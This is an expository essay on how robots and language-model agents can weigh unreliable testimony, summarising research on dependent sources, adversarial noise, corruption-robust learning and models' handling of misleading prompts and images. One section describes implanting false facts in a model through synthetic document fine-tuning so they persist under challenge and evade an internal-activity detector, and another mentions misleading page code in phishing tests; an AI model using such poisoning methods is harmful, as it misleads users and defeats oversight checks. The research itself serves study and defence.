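A robot can estimate how accurate people are without knowing the true answers. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a short derivation to show where the information comes from. The truth, Y, and the reports of three sources, v₁, v₂ and v₃, are each +1 for "blocked" or −1 for "open". The derivation assumes that the two answers are equally common, that each source is as accurate when the truth is "blocked" as when it is "open", and that the sources' errors are independent.

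The product v₁Y is +1 when the first source is right and −1 when it is wrong. If its accuracy is p₁, the average of this product is

a₁ = p₁ − (1 − p₁) = 2p₁ − 1

so a₁ is 1 for a source that is always right and 0 for one that guesses. Since Y² is always 1, v₁v₂ equals (v₁Y)(v₂Y). The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, which gives

a₁a₂ = average of v₁v₂ = 2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1

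The robot can calculate the right-hand side without knowing any true answer. Two sources give one equation with two unknowns, which has many solutions. Three sources give three equations with three unknowns, and multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves

a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃)

Suppose the first and second sources agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So a₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which makes a₁ 0.8 and the first source's accuracy 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for the second source and 0.7 for the third.

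The square root has two solutions, so accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The robot has to assume that its sources are right more often than not, because sources that are usually wrong can agree with each other as often as sources that are usually right.

The estimates also require many questions. Over 100 questions, chance typically moves an agreement rate of 62% up or down by about five percentage points. If the second and third sources happened to agree on 57% of the questions instead of 62%, the first source's estimated accuracy would be 102%, which is impossible. Fu and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over every possible group of three sources, but most robots will meet too few sources in a corridor to do this.

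### When one source copies another

Now let the third source copy the second. Its answers are as accurate as before or better, but its errors are no longer independent.

| Source | Accuracy when answering alone | Estimate, no copying | Estimate, third copies second half the time | Estimate, third always copies second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
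| Third | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

With full copying, the second and third sources agree on every question, so a₂a₃ is 1. If the sources were independent, as the method assumes, this could happen only if both were perfect. The first source agrees with them 74% of the time, so the method estimates its accuracy as 0.74. The robot then sides with the second and third sources whenever they disagree with the first, and is right 80% of the time, compared with 90% if it had followed the first source alone. Copying on only half of the questions is enough to make the method rank the best source last. More questions don't help, because they only make the robot more certain of the same agreement rates.

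Two colleagues who both say "open" every morning have the same effect. They get a perfect score because they always agree, even though neither has copied the other. They violate the assumption that each source is equally accurate on both answers.

Fu and colleagues' method can handle dependent sources if the user specifies which sources depend on each other, because it then forms groups of three only from independent sources. If there are only three sources and one copies another, no such group exists, so the robot has to find another person to ask. The method also requires knowing which sources copy, and the next study suggests that this is hard to infer from the answers.

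#### An example with real sources

Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found the same reversal when the sources were language models. She put multiple-choice questions to 13 agents that ran on only five models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the six agents running on Llama 3.2 were right between 43% and 49% of the time, and the four running on Qwen2.5 between 76% and 83%.

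| How the answers were combined | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% |
| Dawid-Skene | 50.0% |
| Related agents share one vote | 71.6% |
| Best single agent, chosen using known answers | 82.3% |

Dawid-Skene rated the Llama agents as the most reliable and chose their most common answer on 98.8% of questions. In her simulation of 13 independent agents, the method was right 99.2% of the time, compared with 97.8% for majority vote, so dependence among the agents caused the failure.

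Berti-Equille's method gives each of k related agents about 1/k of a vote. In Bayes' rule, this means raising each agent's likelihood to the power 1/k, so k copies of the same evidence count roughly once. The method helped here because the largest group was also the weakest. When she added ten slightly altered copies of the strongest agent, majority vote rose to 80.8%, while her method stayed at 71% to 72% because it discounted these copies too.

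A robot would therefore need to know whether its largest group of agreeing sources is better or worse than the rest. Berti-Equille tested whether the answers alone could show this, using 2,852 combinations of agents and benchmarks. Neither of the two statistics she tried did much better than chance when she pooled the benchmarks.

Looking for shared mistakes also failed. In another test, she added a group of artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Once they were in the majority, their answers were presumed true, so they appeared to make no mistakes.

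Having a few known answers worked much better. Using 20 labelled questions to choose the best single agent beat every method of combining answers on three of the four benchmarks. On MMLU, this approach was right 80.5% of the time. A robot's equivalent of a labelled question is a report whose outcome it has seen. Collecting twenty of these may be easier than finding out how a whole office gets its information. However, choosing the best person may help less, because the gaps between people may be smaller than those between a strong and a weak language model.

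### Errors chosen to mislead

A copier misleads the robot by accident. An adversary can choose each error to do the most damage, and Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, calculated how much of this a learner can tolerate. In their model, each example has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary, who knows the correct rule and everything the learner has done so far. To achieve an error rate below ε, a learner needs the share of such examples to be less than

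ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10%, that is 9.1%.

The proof constructs two worlds that look the same to the learner. Suppose the robot has to learn which corridors its wheels can manage, from one list of usable corridors and one of unusable ones. Plain floors are always usable and stairs never are. In building A, the wheels can manage carpets but not ramps, and in building B it is the other way round. The list of usable corridors then looks like this:

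| | Building A | Building B |
|---|---|---|
| True examples | 90 plain, 10 carpeted | 90 plain, 10 ramped |
| False examples | 10 ramped | 10 carpeted |
| What the robot receives | 90 plain, 10 carpeted, 10 ramped | 90 plain, 10 carpeted, 10 ramped |

The adversary does the same with the list of unusable corridors. Ten of the 110 examples are false (9.1%), and the robot cannot tell which building it is in. Whatever rule it picks will misclassify a tenth of the usable corridors or a tenth of the unusable ones in at least one of the buildings. A list ten times as long would not help, because the proportions would be the same.

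It follows from the formula that a share β of malicious examples can force an error rate of β/(1 − β), which is 25% when β is 20%. With the same share of random errors, Angluin and Laird's learner can get arbitrarily close to the correct rule by collecting more reports. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the same contrast for several other adversarial models, in which the error rate essentially cannot fall below the noise rate.

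The limit holds for any learning problem with two possible rules that disagree about two cases, one in each direction, and agree about two others. But it assumes that the robot commits to a single rule. A robot that tossed a coin for each carpet and ramp would be wrong about 5% of usable corridors and 5% of unusable ones in either building, which is half the worst-case error of a robot that commits to one rule.

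Learning is possible below the limit. Kearns and Li show that picking the rule with the fewest disagreements works if the malicious share is less than a quarter of ε. Closer to the limit, the number of examples rises steeply. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that it must be at least of the order of

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

where Δ is the distance below the limit and d measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. Very close to the limit, the first term dominates, so halving the distance quadruples the number of examples.

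The limit describes the worst case, since few people in an office would plan their lies this carefully. But the proof does not depend on the adversary's motive. If staff in building A answer honestly from an old leaflet that lists ramps as suitable, the robot receives the same misleading examples.

### When most reports may be false

If more than half of the reports may be false, the false ones can describe a complete alternative that looks more convincing than the truth. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that a learner can still narrow down the possibilities when only a share α of the data is genuine and the rest can be anything.

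*List-decodable learning* returns a short list of answers, at least one of which should be close to the truth. Suppose 100 people tell the robot how far away a storeroom is, and it can assume only that at least 30 of them are honest and roughly right. It finds 30 answers around 40 metres, 35 around 90 metres and 35 around 150 metres. The largest group isn't necessarily right, because false reports can form groups of any size. But the right answer must have at least 30 reports near it, and 100 reports can contain at most three separate groups of that size, so the robot can keep 40, 90 and 150 metres as candidates and discard all other distances. More generally, if at least a fraction α of the reports are honest and roughly right, there are at most 1/α separate candidates.

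This depends on the genuine reports having some structure. If honest people's estimates ranged from 20 to 100 metres, the groups would overlap and the robot could not separate them as clearly.

A small trusted sample can then pick out the right candidate. In the *semi-verified* model of Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, the learner has a few data points that it knows to be genuine, in addition to the untrusted data. If the robot drives to the storeroom once and measures 43 metres, it can discard 90 and 150. The measurement can be fairly rough because it only has to distinguish between the candidates.

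The method saves more work when the answer has many parts. Suppose the people had described a whole building, with 200 distances, and their reports had produced three candidate maps. Measuring the building from scratch would take all 200 measurements, but a handful could identify the right map if the robot measured distances on which the maps differ. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) makes the general point that a trusted sample can help even when it is much smaller than the number of quantities to estimate. It adds that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, which leave the learner with a poor final answer. The robot would therefore still have to correct the details of its chosen map with its own sensors.

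### More data for a wrong model

If the likelihoods that the robot puts into Bayes' rule are wrong, more reports can make it more certain of a false answer.

Suppose the freight lift is open, but 60% of the people the robot asks have read an outdated notice and say it is "closed". The other 40% say "open". The robot doesn't know about the notice. It assumes that everyone is 80% accurate and errs independently, so each "closed" multiplies the odds of a closure by 4 and each "open" divides them by 4. After 50 answers, 30 of them "closed", it has multiplied the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. Even if it started with a probability of only 0.2 that the lift was closed, it is now almost certain of it. Another 50 answers with the same split would multiply the odds by about a million again.

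Neither of the robot's hypotheses fits what it hears. If the lift were closed, it would expect 80% of people to say so, and if it were open, 20%. The actual 60% is closer to 80%. The general measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

D(h) = Σ q(o) ln( q(o) / P(o | h) )

where q(o) is the actual frequency of report o, and P(o | h) is the probability that the robot's model gives it under hypothesis h. D is 0.10 for "closed" and 0.38 for "open". With each report, the logarithm of the odds moves by the difference between the two values on average, so the belief settles on the hypothesis with the smallest D. If one hypothesis predicts the reports exactly, its D is 0 and no other can beat it. If none does, the closest one wins, even if it is false.

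The three-source method went wrong in the same way. Its model did not include copying, so it estimated the accuracies that would best explain the agreement if no source had copied another.

Angluin and Laird give an example in which even independent errors lead a learner to the wrong rule, because the error rate differs between situations. To restate this with corridors, suppose a and b are both open. A tenth of the reports concern a, and 60% of those are false. The rest concern b, and 48% of those are false. Fewer than half of all reports, 49.2%, are false and so disagree with the correct rule, but only 47.2% disagree with the rule "a is blocked, b is open". With enough reports, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will choose the wrong one.

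A better error model helps, though perhaps less than its builder hopes. Suppose the robot also considers that the lift may be open while 60% of people have read an outdated notice. This hypothesis predicts the reports exactly, but so does the hypothesis that the lift is closed and people are only 60% accurate. No number of reports can distinguish the two, so their relative odds don't change. The robot is now rightly unsure instead of certain of something false, and it has to look at the lift to find out more.

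Even the robot with the wrong model can correct its belief by checking the lift itself. If its sensor is right 90% of the time, each independent "open" reading divides the odds of a closure by 9, and seven such readings outweigh the 50 answers. A wrong model of people does limited damage if the robot keeps observing and models its own sensor correctly, but the robot has to go to the lift to take those readings.

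### When the agent chooses its own data

The learners discussed so far receive examples that someone else selects. *Corruption-robust reinforcement learning* studies agents whose own choices, like the robot's, affect what they observe. Researchers measure an agent's *regret*, which is how much less total reward it earns than the best fixed way of acting would have earned.

With clean data, regret over T trips grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per trip shrinks towards zero. An adversary then alters some of the agent's observations, and C is the total size of the changes. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, developed a method for agents that learn a transition model . When an adversary corrupts the transitions, their agent's regret grows as

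√T + C

leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. Their method gives each observation a weight that depends on how uncertain the model is about it.

A fixed number of false observations therefore does less harm per trip as the trips add up, but a fixed proportion does not. Suppose an adversary corrupts one trip in a hundred, each by one unit. After 10,000 trips, the formula gives 100 + 100, or 0.02 per trip. After a million, it gives 1,000 + 10,000, or 0.011 per trip. The average can never fall below 0.01, a limit similar to the one in Kearns and Li's result. The agent doesn't always need to know C in advance. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) treats the unknown amount of corruption as something the algorithm works out as it learns.

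Corruption can do more damage when it affects actions the agent rarely takes. Many algorithms for changing environments correct for this rarity by dividing an observed reward by the probability of the action that led to it. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) points out that this can give an observation a very large weight. If the robot takes a corridor on 2% of trips, each reward it observes there is multiplied by 50, even if the observation is false. In the problems the paper studies, the reward depends on d features of an action, and the unavoidable loss from corruption is proportional to d × C.

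In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) studied Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. Each reward has a probability ε of coming from an adversary. Their algorithm leaves out extreme rewards when averaging and rejects any average outside a plausible range that narrows as data accumulates. The error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, but only down to a level of order √ε, which they prove no algorithm can avoid.

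Because of the square root, even rare corruption causes a surprisingly large error. The square root arises because Maity and Mitra allow genuine rewards to include rare, very large values. A reward of 10 that occurs 1% of the time raises the average by 0.1 while adding only about 1 to the variance. An adversary who controls 1% of rewards can imitate such events or hide them, and the learner can't tell whether they are real. An ε of 0.01 produces an error of about 0.1, and an ε of 0.04 produces an error of about 0.2.

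Their proof also assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A delivery robot that avoids a corridor after a warning breaks this assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Sometimes the trouble is concentrated in one place, as when someone moves a barrier at the same junction before every trip. In *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) note that C then grows with every trip, so bounds based on total corruption allow a constant loss per trip, however many trips the robot makes. Their algorithm avoids this by learning separately what to do after each possible outcome at the unpredictable step. The robot learns the best route from each place the barrier might send it, even though it can't learn where the barrier will be.

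The robot needs many more trips if there are several such steps. In an environment with 20 states and 4 actions, each additional unpredictable step multiplies the bound on regret by 40, so the robot needs 1,600 times as many trips to guarantee the same average loss. If the unpredictable steps directly follow one another, it needs 80 times as many trips. Both figures assume that the robot knows which steps are unpredictable. Schlisselberg and colleagues also have a version without that assumption, but its regret grows faster, as the number of trips to the power 2/3.

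None of these algorithms receives testimony. Their results apply to a robot that records a person's report, such as "the corridor is blocked", as one of its own observations, because a false report then becomes a corrupted observation and adds to C. If the log marks which entries came from people, the robot has an advantage over the learners in these proofs, which have no information about which observations an adversary has altered. The robot can use its own measurements as the trusted sample in the semi-verified model, as long as its sensors are reliable and it sometimes visits places where the reports conflict.

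## Agents that start from a language model trained on human text

The delivery robot began with a nearly empty model of its building and filled it in from trips, sensor readings and reports. Many current robots and software agents, like the sidewalk robot in *WayTrace*, start with much more because they plan with a language model or a vision-language model trained on a huge amount of human writing. On an agent's first day in a new office, its language model can already supply the facts that offices have fire doors and that cleaners often come in the evening.

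Much of that writing is testimony, but training only adjusts the network's internal numbers, its *weights*, to predict text better. It doesn't record who made each claim. If the model generates the claim that fire doors stay shut, nobody can look up whether this came from a building code or from a thousand copies of one mistaken web page. There is also no record of evidence for the claim like the receptionist's 8 true reports and 2 false ones.

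Training can still affect how much weight a model gives different kinds of sources. So can the *prompt*, the text the model receives when someone uses it. In models that take images, the balance between words and pictures can also affect this weighting.

### What training does with good and bad sources

An encyclopedia article is usually more useful for predicting other texts than an anonymous forum post is, so a model might learn to absorb more from text that looks like an encyclopedia. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, with experiments first released in 2023. Their main model had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small today.

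1. They took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra.
2. In a first round of *fine-tuning*, or further training, the model received questions with answers ("What did xyz do? Queen") and separate definitions ("xyz Cleopatra"). Each definition began with one of two random strings, which we can call tag A and tag B. Definitions with tag A always agreed with the answers, and those with tag B never did.
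3. In a second round, the model received only definitions, for new people. All of them were correct, but some had tag A and some had tag B.
4. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases.

The model was better at answering questions about people whose definitions had tag A. Nothing in the second round rewarded this difference, so the first round must have changed how the model learned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect small but significant over 20 runs, and report its size only in graphs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

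The model could also absorb a false definition because its tag was usually reliable. In a variation of the experiment, definitions with tag A were right for 95% of people, and those with tag B were wrong for 95%. The model absorbed the false definitions with tag A more than the true ones with tag B, even though its own training questions contradicted the false ones.

It is less clear why, on direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", the model did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with tag A. Perhaps it had mostly learned to discount tag B. However, when the researchers merged the two rounds into one, the model did better on definitions with tag A.

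The best-supported explanation is that, after the first round, a definition with tag A pushed the weights in a direction more like that of the matching questions than a definition with tag B did. Learning a definition with tag A should therefore also improve the answers. The cause of this similarity is unclear, and in a July 2024 post on his website, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov wrote that the team was still not sure how to explain the effect.

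Later work gives mixed support. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which putting a fixed string in front of useful documents helped a model answer questions about them. "Useful" meant that the training data often covered the same subject, not that the documents were accurate. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained much larger models on invented documents and report in an appendix that the apparent credibility of the source made little difference. A builder therefore can't assume that a model learned to discount bad sources during training.

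When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put each tagged definition directly in front of the question, the model also learned to use definitions with tag A and ignore those with tag B. Here the source is still visible when the model answers, as it is when someone adds a colleague's message to a robot's prompt.

### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

A *knowledge conflict* arises when the prompt contradicts information stored in the model's weights. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt stating that the capital of France is London.

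Whether a model follows false text in its prompt or relies on its stored knowledge depends a lot on how the text is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier results that seem to disagree. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and seven models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that argued for the wrong answer, and models switched to it about 96% of the time. Another study, from 2022, found that models almost stop using their stored knowledge when the prompt contains many passages that support the same answer.

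None of this indicates whether a claim is accurate. The agent may give more weight to a visitor who tells a long, coherent story about the short corridor than to a receptionist who says "It's blocked." It could also count five forwarded copies of one email as five supporting passages, which is the copying problem again.

#### Suggestions from a professor, a friend and a dog

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single suggestion changes a model's answers. The researchers gave three small open models multiple-choice questions and added a suggestion, often wrong, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)." In other versions, they replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". They ran each version 200 to 500 times to estimate the probability of every answer.

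On average, the suggestion added about the same amount to the log-odds of that option, whether the model had given it a probability of 10% or 90% beforehand. This is equivalent to multiplying the odds by a constant, as Bayes' rule does with a likelihood ratio. The response therefore has the right form, but the multiplier may not match the source's reliability.

The professor influenced the models most, while the friend and the dog had nearly the same effect as each other. SmolLM3's reasoning output included the sentence "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is."

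Guo and colleagues then stated the source's accuracy in the prompt. If a source picks the correct option out of four with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random, the correct multiplier is

r / ((1 − r) / 3) = 3r / (1 − r)

An accuracy of 80% gives a multiplier of 12. At 25% the source is guessing and the multiplier is 1, so the suggestion should change nothing. At 10% the multiplier is 1/3, so the suggestion should make the suggested answer less probable. But the two models in this test, from the Qwen and Gemma families, moved substantially towards the suggested answer even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at 25% or at zero. Explicit warnings not to trust the source reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. The models did move away from C when the prompt said that the answer was not C, so they could use a direct negative statement, but they failed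 to treat a low accuracy as evidence against the suggested answer.

How far a model moved also depended on the question and the option suggested, in a similar way for all three sources. The correlation between the dog's effect and the friend's was 0.78 to 0.89. If one person's suggestion moves a model on a question, other people's suggestions are therefore likely to move it too.

Training that rewards agreement is one possible cause. Guo and colleagues trained a very small network to follow hints from an informative source and an uninformative one, rewarding it equally for following either. It learned to move clearly towards the uninformative source's hints, though less than towards the other's. This shows that such rewards can produce the error, but not that they did so in the three language models. Those models have only 2 or 3 billion parameters. Larger ones may do better, as GPT-5.6 Sol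 did with Chu and Huang's unreliable partners.

#### Labels and records

A label such as "expert" can be useful evidence if the robot knows nothing else about a person. According to *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), answers attributed to human experts influenced models more than answers attributed to other language models. But whether each attributed answer was right was random, so the experts in the experiment were no more accurate than the other sources. The models could not learn this because they never saw a source's earlier results.

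Models can make some use of such results. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work called Epistemic Context Learning, in which models adjusted how much they relied on other agents based on their past dealings with them. It also describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that separates misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but not using the judgment. A better record of the receptionist's reports can fix the first error, but with the second the model already has the right figure, so the builder has to move the calculation somewhere else.

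*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses a measure that a builder could apply to any numerical question. Four people give estimates, one of them, a, differs from the others, whose mean is c, and the model answers ŷ. The weight of the odd one out is

(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Suppose three colleagues' estimates of a corridor's length average 40 metres, a fourth colleague says 60, and the model answers 50. The fourth colleague's weight is then 0.5. If all four were equally accurate and erred independently, a simple average would be appropriate, giving 45 metres and a weight of 0.25. A builder can test whether presentation affects the weight by rewording the fourth colleague's message in a more confident or more technical style and repeating the question, with the colleague's track record unchanged.

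#### True news that arrives after training

An agent may defer too easily, or it may reject a true report because its stored knowledge is out of date. The evidence for the second risk is less direct. Slocum and colleagues asked models about events that happened after their training data ended. The unmodified model declined to answer about half of the time, on the grounds that the event was too recent. When it did answer, it often favoured a false version in which the event had not happened. The researchers had picked newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and surprising news is improbable given only older text.

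Giving surprising news a low probability can be correct under Bayes' rule, but treating old knowledge as current is a mistake, as with the robot that skipped the prediction step and used an hour-old reading. Suppose a language model's stored knowledge puts the canteen on the ground floor with a probability of 98%, and a colleague who is 80% accurate says that it has moved. With these figures, the report raises the probability of a move from 2% to only 8%. But if canteens have a 20% chance of moving in the time since the training data ended, the probability of a move is about 22% before the report and 52% after it. A robot's program should therefore store the date on which the model's training data ended and lower its confidence in that knowledge as time passes, faster for canteens than for staircases.

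### When words contradict a picture

A vision-language model may be told that "the corridor is clear" while the camera image shows a ladder. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on this kind of conflict. For each question about a picture, they had GPT-4o write one description supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. They also told the models that the text might contain errors.

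The table shows results for VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about photographs. The last column includes only cases where the model gave one answer from the picture alone and a different answer from the text alone, and it excludes replies that matched neither answer.

| Model | Correct with picture only | Correct with picture and false text | Share that followed the false text |
|---|---|---|---|
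| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86% | 51% | 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83% | 43% | 68% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 86% |

The open models scored highest with the picture alone, but their scores fell the most when false text was added. A builder who chose a model by its picture-only score would have picked Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored lower than Claude Sonnet with false text. Qwen2-VL-7B's score fell 35 points even though it rarely adopted the false answer, so many of its replies probably matched neither the picture nor the text.

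Some reliance on text is reasonable when a model reads pictures badly. With the picture alone, Claude Sonnet was right 87% of the time on documents and only 56% of the time on mathematical figures. It followed the false text in 3% of conflicts about documents and 29% of conflicts about mathematical figures. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. A reliable system should not follow false text as readily as true text, but Claude Haiku, a smaller model, sided with the text in 87% of conflicts when the text was right and 83% when it was wrong.

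Telling a model to focus on the image reduced its bias toward text only slightly. Qwen2-VL-7B's preference for text was 16.8% when told to focus on the text and 14.2% when told to focus on the image. Putting the text before the image made the bias worse. Fine-tuning on examples with true, false and irrelevant text reduced it, even with little data. Deng and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because these models start out as language models and are trained on far more plain text than text paired with images.

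Another test resembled an attack on a software agent. The models had to identify the brand behind a web page from a screenshot and the page's code, where a phishing site can insert another company's name. When the code was misleading, the accuracy of the open model Molmo-7B-D fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet stayed at about 90%.

All of these models are now old, though research on the problem continues, for example in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026). Deng and colleagues also tested only question answering. A model that steers a robot turns the same inputs into movements and could be more or less prone to error, so a builder would have to test the control model itself with false instructions and captions.

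The robot can weigh the image against the receptionist's report itself, rather than leaving that to the network. It first gives the model only the camera image and asks whether the corridor is open, then combines the answer with her report using Bayes' rule. Suppose the model classifies such images correctly 90% of the time and outputs "open", while the receptionist says "blocked". Her report raises the odds of a blockage from 1:4 to 1:1, and the model's answer lowers them to 1:9, a probability of 0.10, so the robot should take the short corridor. This assumes that the model's errors are independent of hers, which is more plausible if her report isn't in the model's input.

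### How far a false belief spreads

Researchers sometimes implant false facts in a language model, for example to test how it behaves when it treats a situation as real. Their results also indicate what may happen when a widespread error gets into the training data. In this work, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods:

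- a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written
- a direct edit of the weights that store a fact, one sentence at a time
- *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook pages and other documents that take the fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

They then asked about the false fact indirectly, by having the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. After training on the documents, the model generally gave answers consistent with the false fact. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The prompt had similar effects, but direct edits seldom affected answers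 beyond the edited statement.

Slocum and colleagues challenged both models by telling them that part of their training had been false and that they should use common sense, or by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents usually kept it and argued back with details from the invented articles. Letting a similarly trained model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), made almost no difference.

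Claims that contradict basic science were less stable. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text. A builder who checks a robot's planner by asking it whether a claim is true could therefore get the right answer from a model that still acts on the false claim.

Plausible errors were also the hardest to detect from the network's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on that activity to separate false statements from true ones. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Honest mistakes by coworkers are usually plausible in this way.

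A single wrong web page is unlikely to affect a model as much as 40,000 consistent documents. Variety also mattered, since the false fact spread less when the training data only paraphrased one text. The closest natural equivalent is an error repeated in many kinds of writing, such as a popular myth.

### Where to keep what people tell the robot

Suppose a robot uses a language model, and the receptionist tells the robot that the east lift has closed for good. The builder can fine-tune the model on her statement, put it in the prompt, or record it in a separate belief store. A belief store is a database of probabilities that also records the *provenance* of each one, meaning the observation or report it came from.

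| Where the fact is kept | Effect on related answers | When someone disputes it | Record of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, after fine-tuning | Usually broad | The model usually defends it | None |
| Prompt | Broad while the text is there | The model often gives way | The words stay readable |
| Belief store | Only where the program uses it | Bayes' rule sets the change | Whatever the builder logs |

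Fine-tuning suits general skills better than reports about one building. It needs thousands of documents per fact, and it is effective because what the model learns spreads beyond those documents, which means that mistakes spread too. It can also have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models fine-tuned on a single false fact became worse at telling whether various people, places and things were real or fictional, although their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

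Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. When an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters accepted such a fact, its answers almost always cited the prompt as the source, which the researchers counted as a failure. They fine-tuned the model on documents about false facts, each preceded by the fact it was about. The share of answers that relied on a new false fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000.

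A robot benefits from the ordinary model's habit of attributing claims to their source. If it writes "According to the message from reception, the lift is closed", the next program, or a person reading the log, can see whose claim it was. When the ordinary model processed a false fact, words such as "wrong" and "false" were also detectable in its internal activity. After the special training, this useful sign of conflict almost disappeared for facts in the marked part of the prompt. Builders therefore have reason to be wary of fine-tuning a planner to accept everything in its prompt without comment.

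Even when a prompt includes the source of a claim, the weight given to the claim still depends on the language model, and Guo and colleagues' results show that the weighting can be very poor. The belief store is the better choice for facts that determine a route. The language model turns "I think there's a ladder down by the fire door" into a claim about a particular corridor, or serves as the speaker model that estimates how probable those words are. Ordinary code then updates the probability and compares the expected times. The planning prompt needs only the result, "take the long corridor", and can leave out the receptionist's words, which might otherwise be counted twice.

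Like any hand-designed map, the store covers only the questions that someone thought of in advance. For other questions, such as what a sign on a door means, the robot has to rely on the model's general knowledge or on text in the prompt. The builder can at least treat that general knowledge as another source and track its accuracy. Suppose the robot asks the model 20 questions about the building and later sees that 12 of the answers were right. With starting counts of 8 true and 2 false, the model's estimated accuracy is 20/30, or 67%. If it errs equally often in both directions, its guess that the short corridor is blocked is too weak to justify taking the long way round. If a visitor agrees with the model after reading the same out-of-date website it learned from, that agreement adds no independent evidence.

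## How unreliable testimony leaves a false picture

Most false reports should do little lasting harm, because the robot eventually sees the place for itself and its own observations outweigh what it heard. The harm lasts when the robot never makes those observations or fails to use them properly. A bad report can cause this by changing where the robot goes, what it looks for or whom it believes.

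### Avoided places

Suppose the receptionist says that builders have closed the short corridor for several months, when in fact it is open. The robot raises its probability of a closure from 0.2 to 0.5, so it takes the long corridor and loses 6 minutes. Because it never sees the short corridor, its probability stays at 0.5 and it loses another 6 minutes on each later trip, or an hour a day if it makes ten trips a day.

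A false report that the corridor is open does less harm than a false report that it is closed. The robot drives in, finds the corridor closed, and takes 20 minutes to make a trip that would have taken 10 by the long route. It loses those 10 minutes only once, because it then corrects its model.

Suppose 100 buildings each have such a robot and a receptionist who is 80% accurate, and the corridor is closed in 20 of them. The receptionists wrongly say "open" in 4 buildings and "blocked" in 16. After one trip, the robots have corrected all 4 false reports of an open corridor and none of the 16 false reports of a blocked one. The robots' average probability of a closure is still 0.2, which is correct, but every remaining mistake is about an open corridor that a robot avoids.

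This kind of error is hard to notice because every delivery arrives. The sign in the log is that the probability for a place hasn't changed since a report came in, and the robot hasn't visited the place since then.

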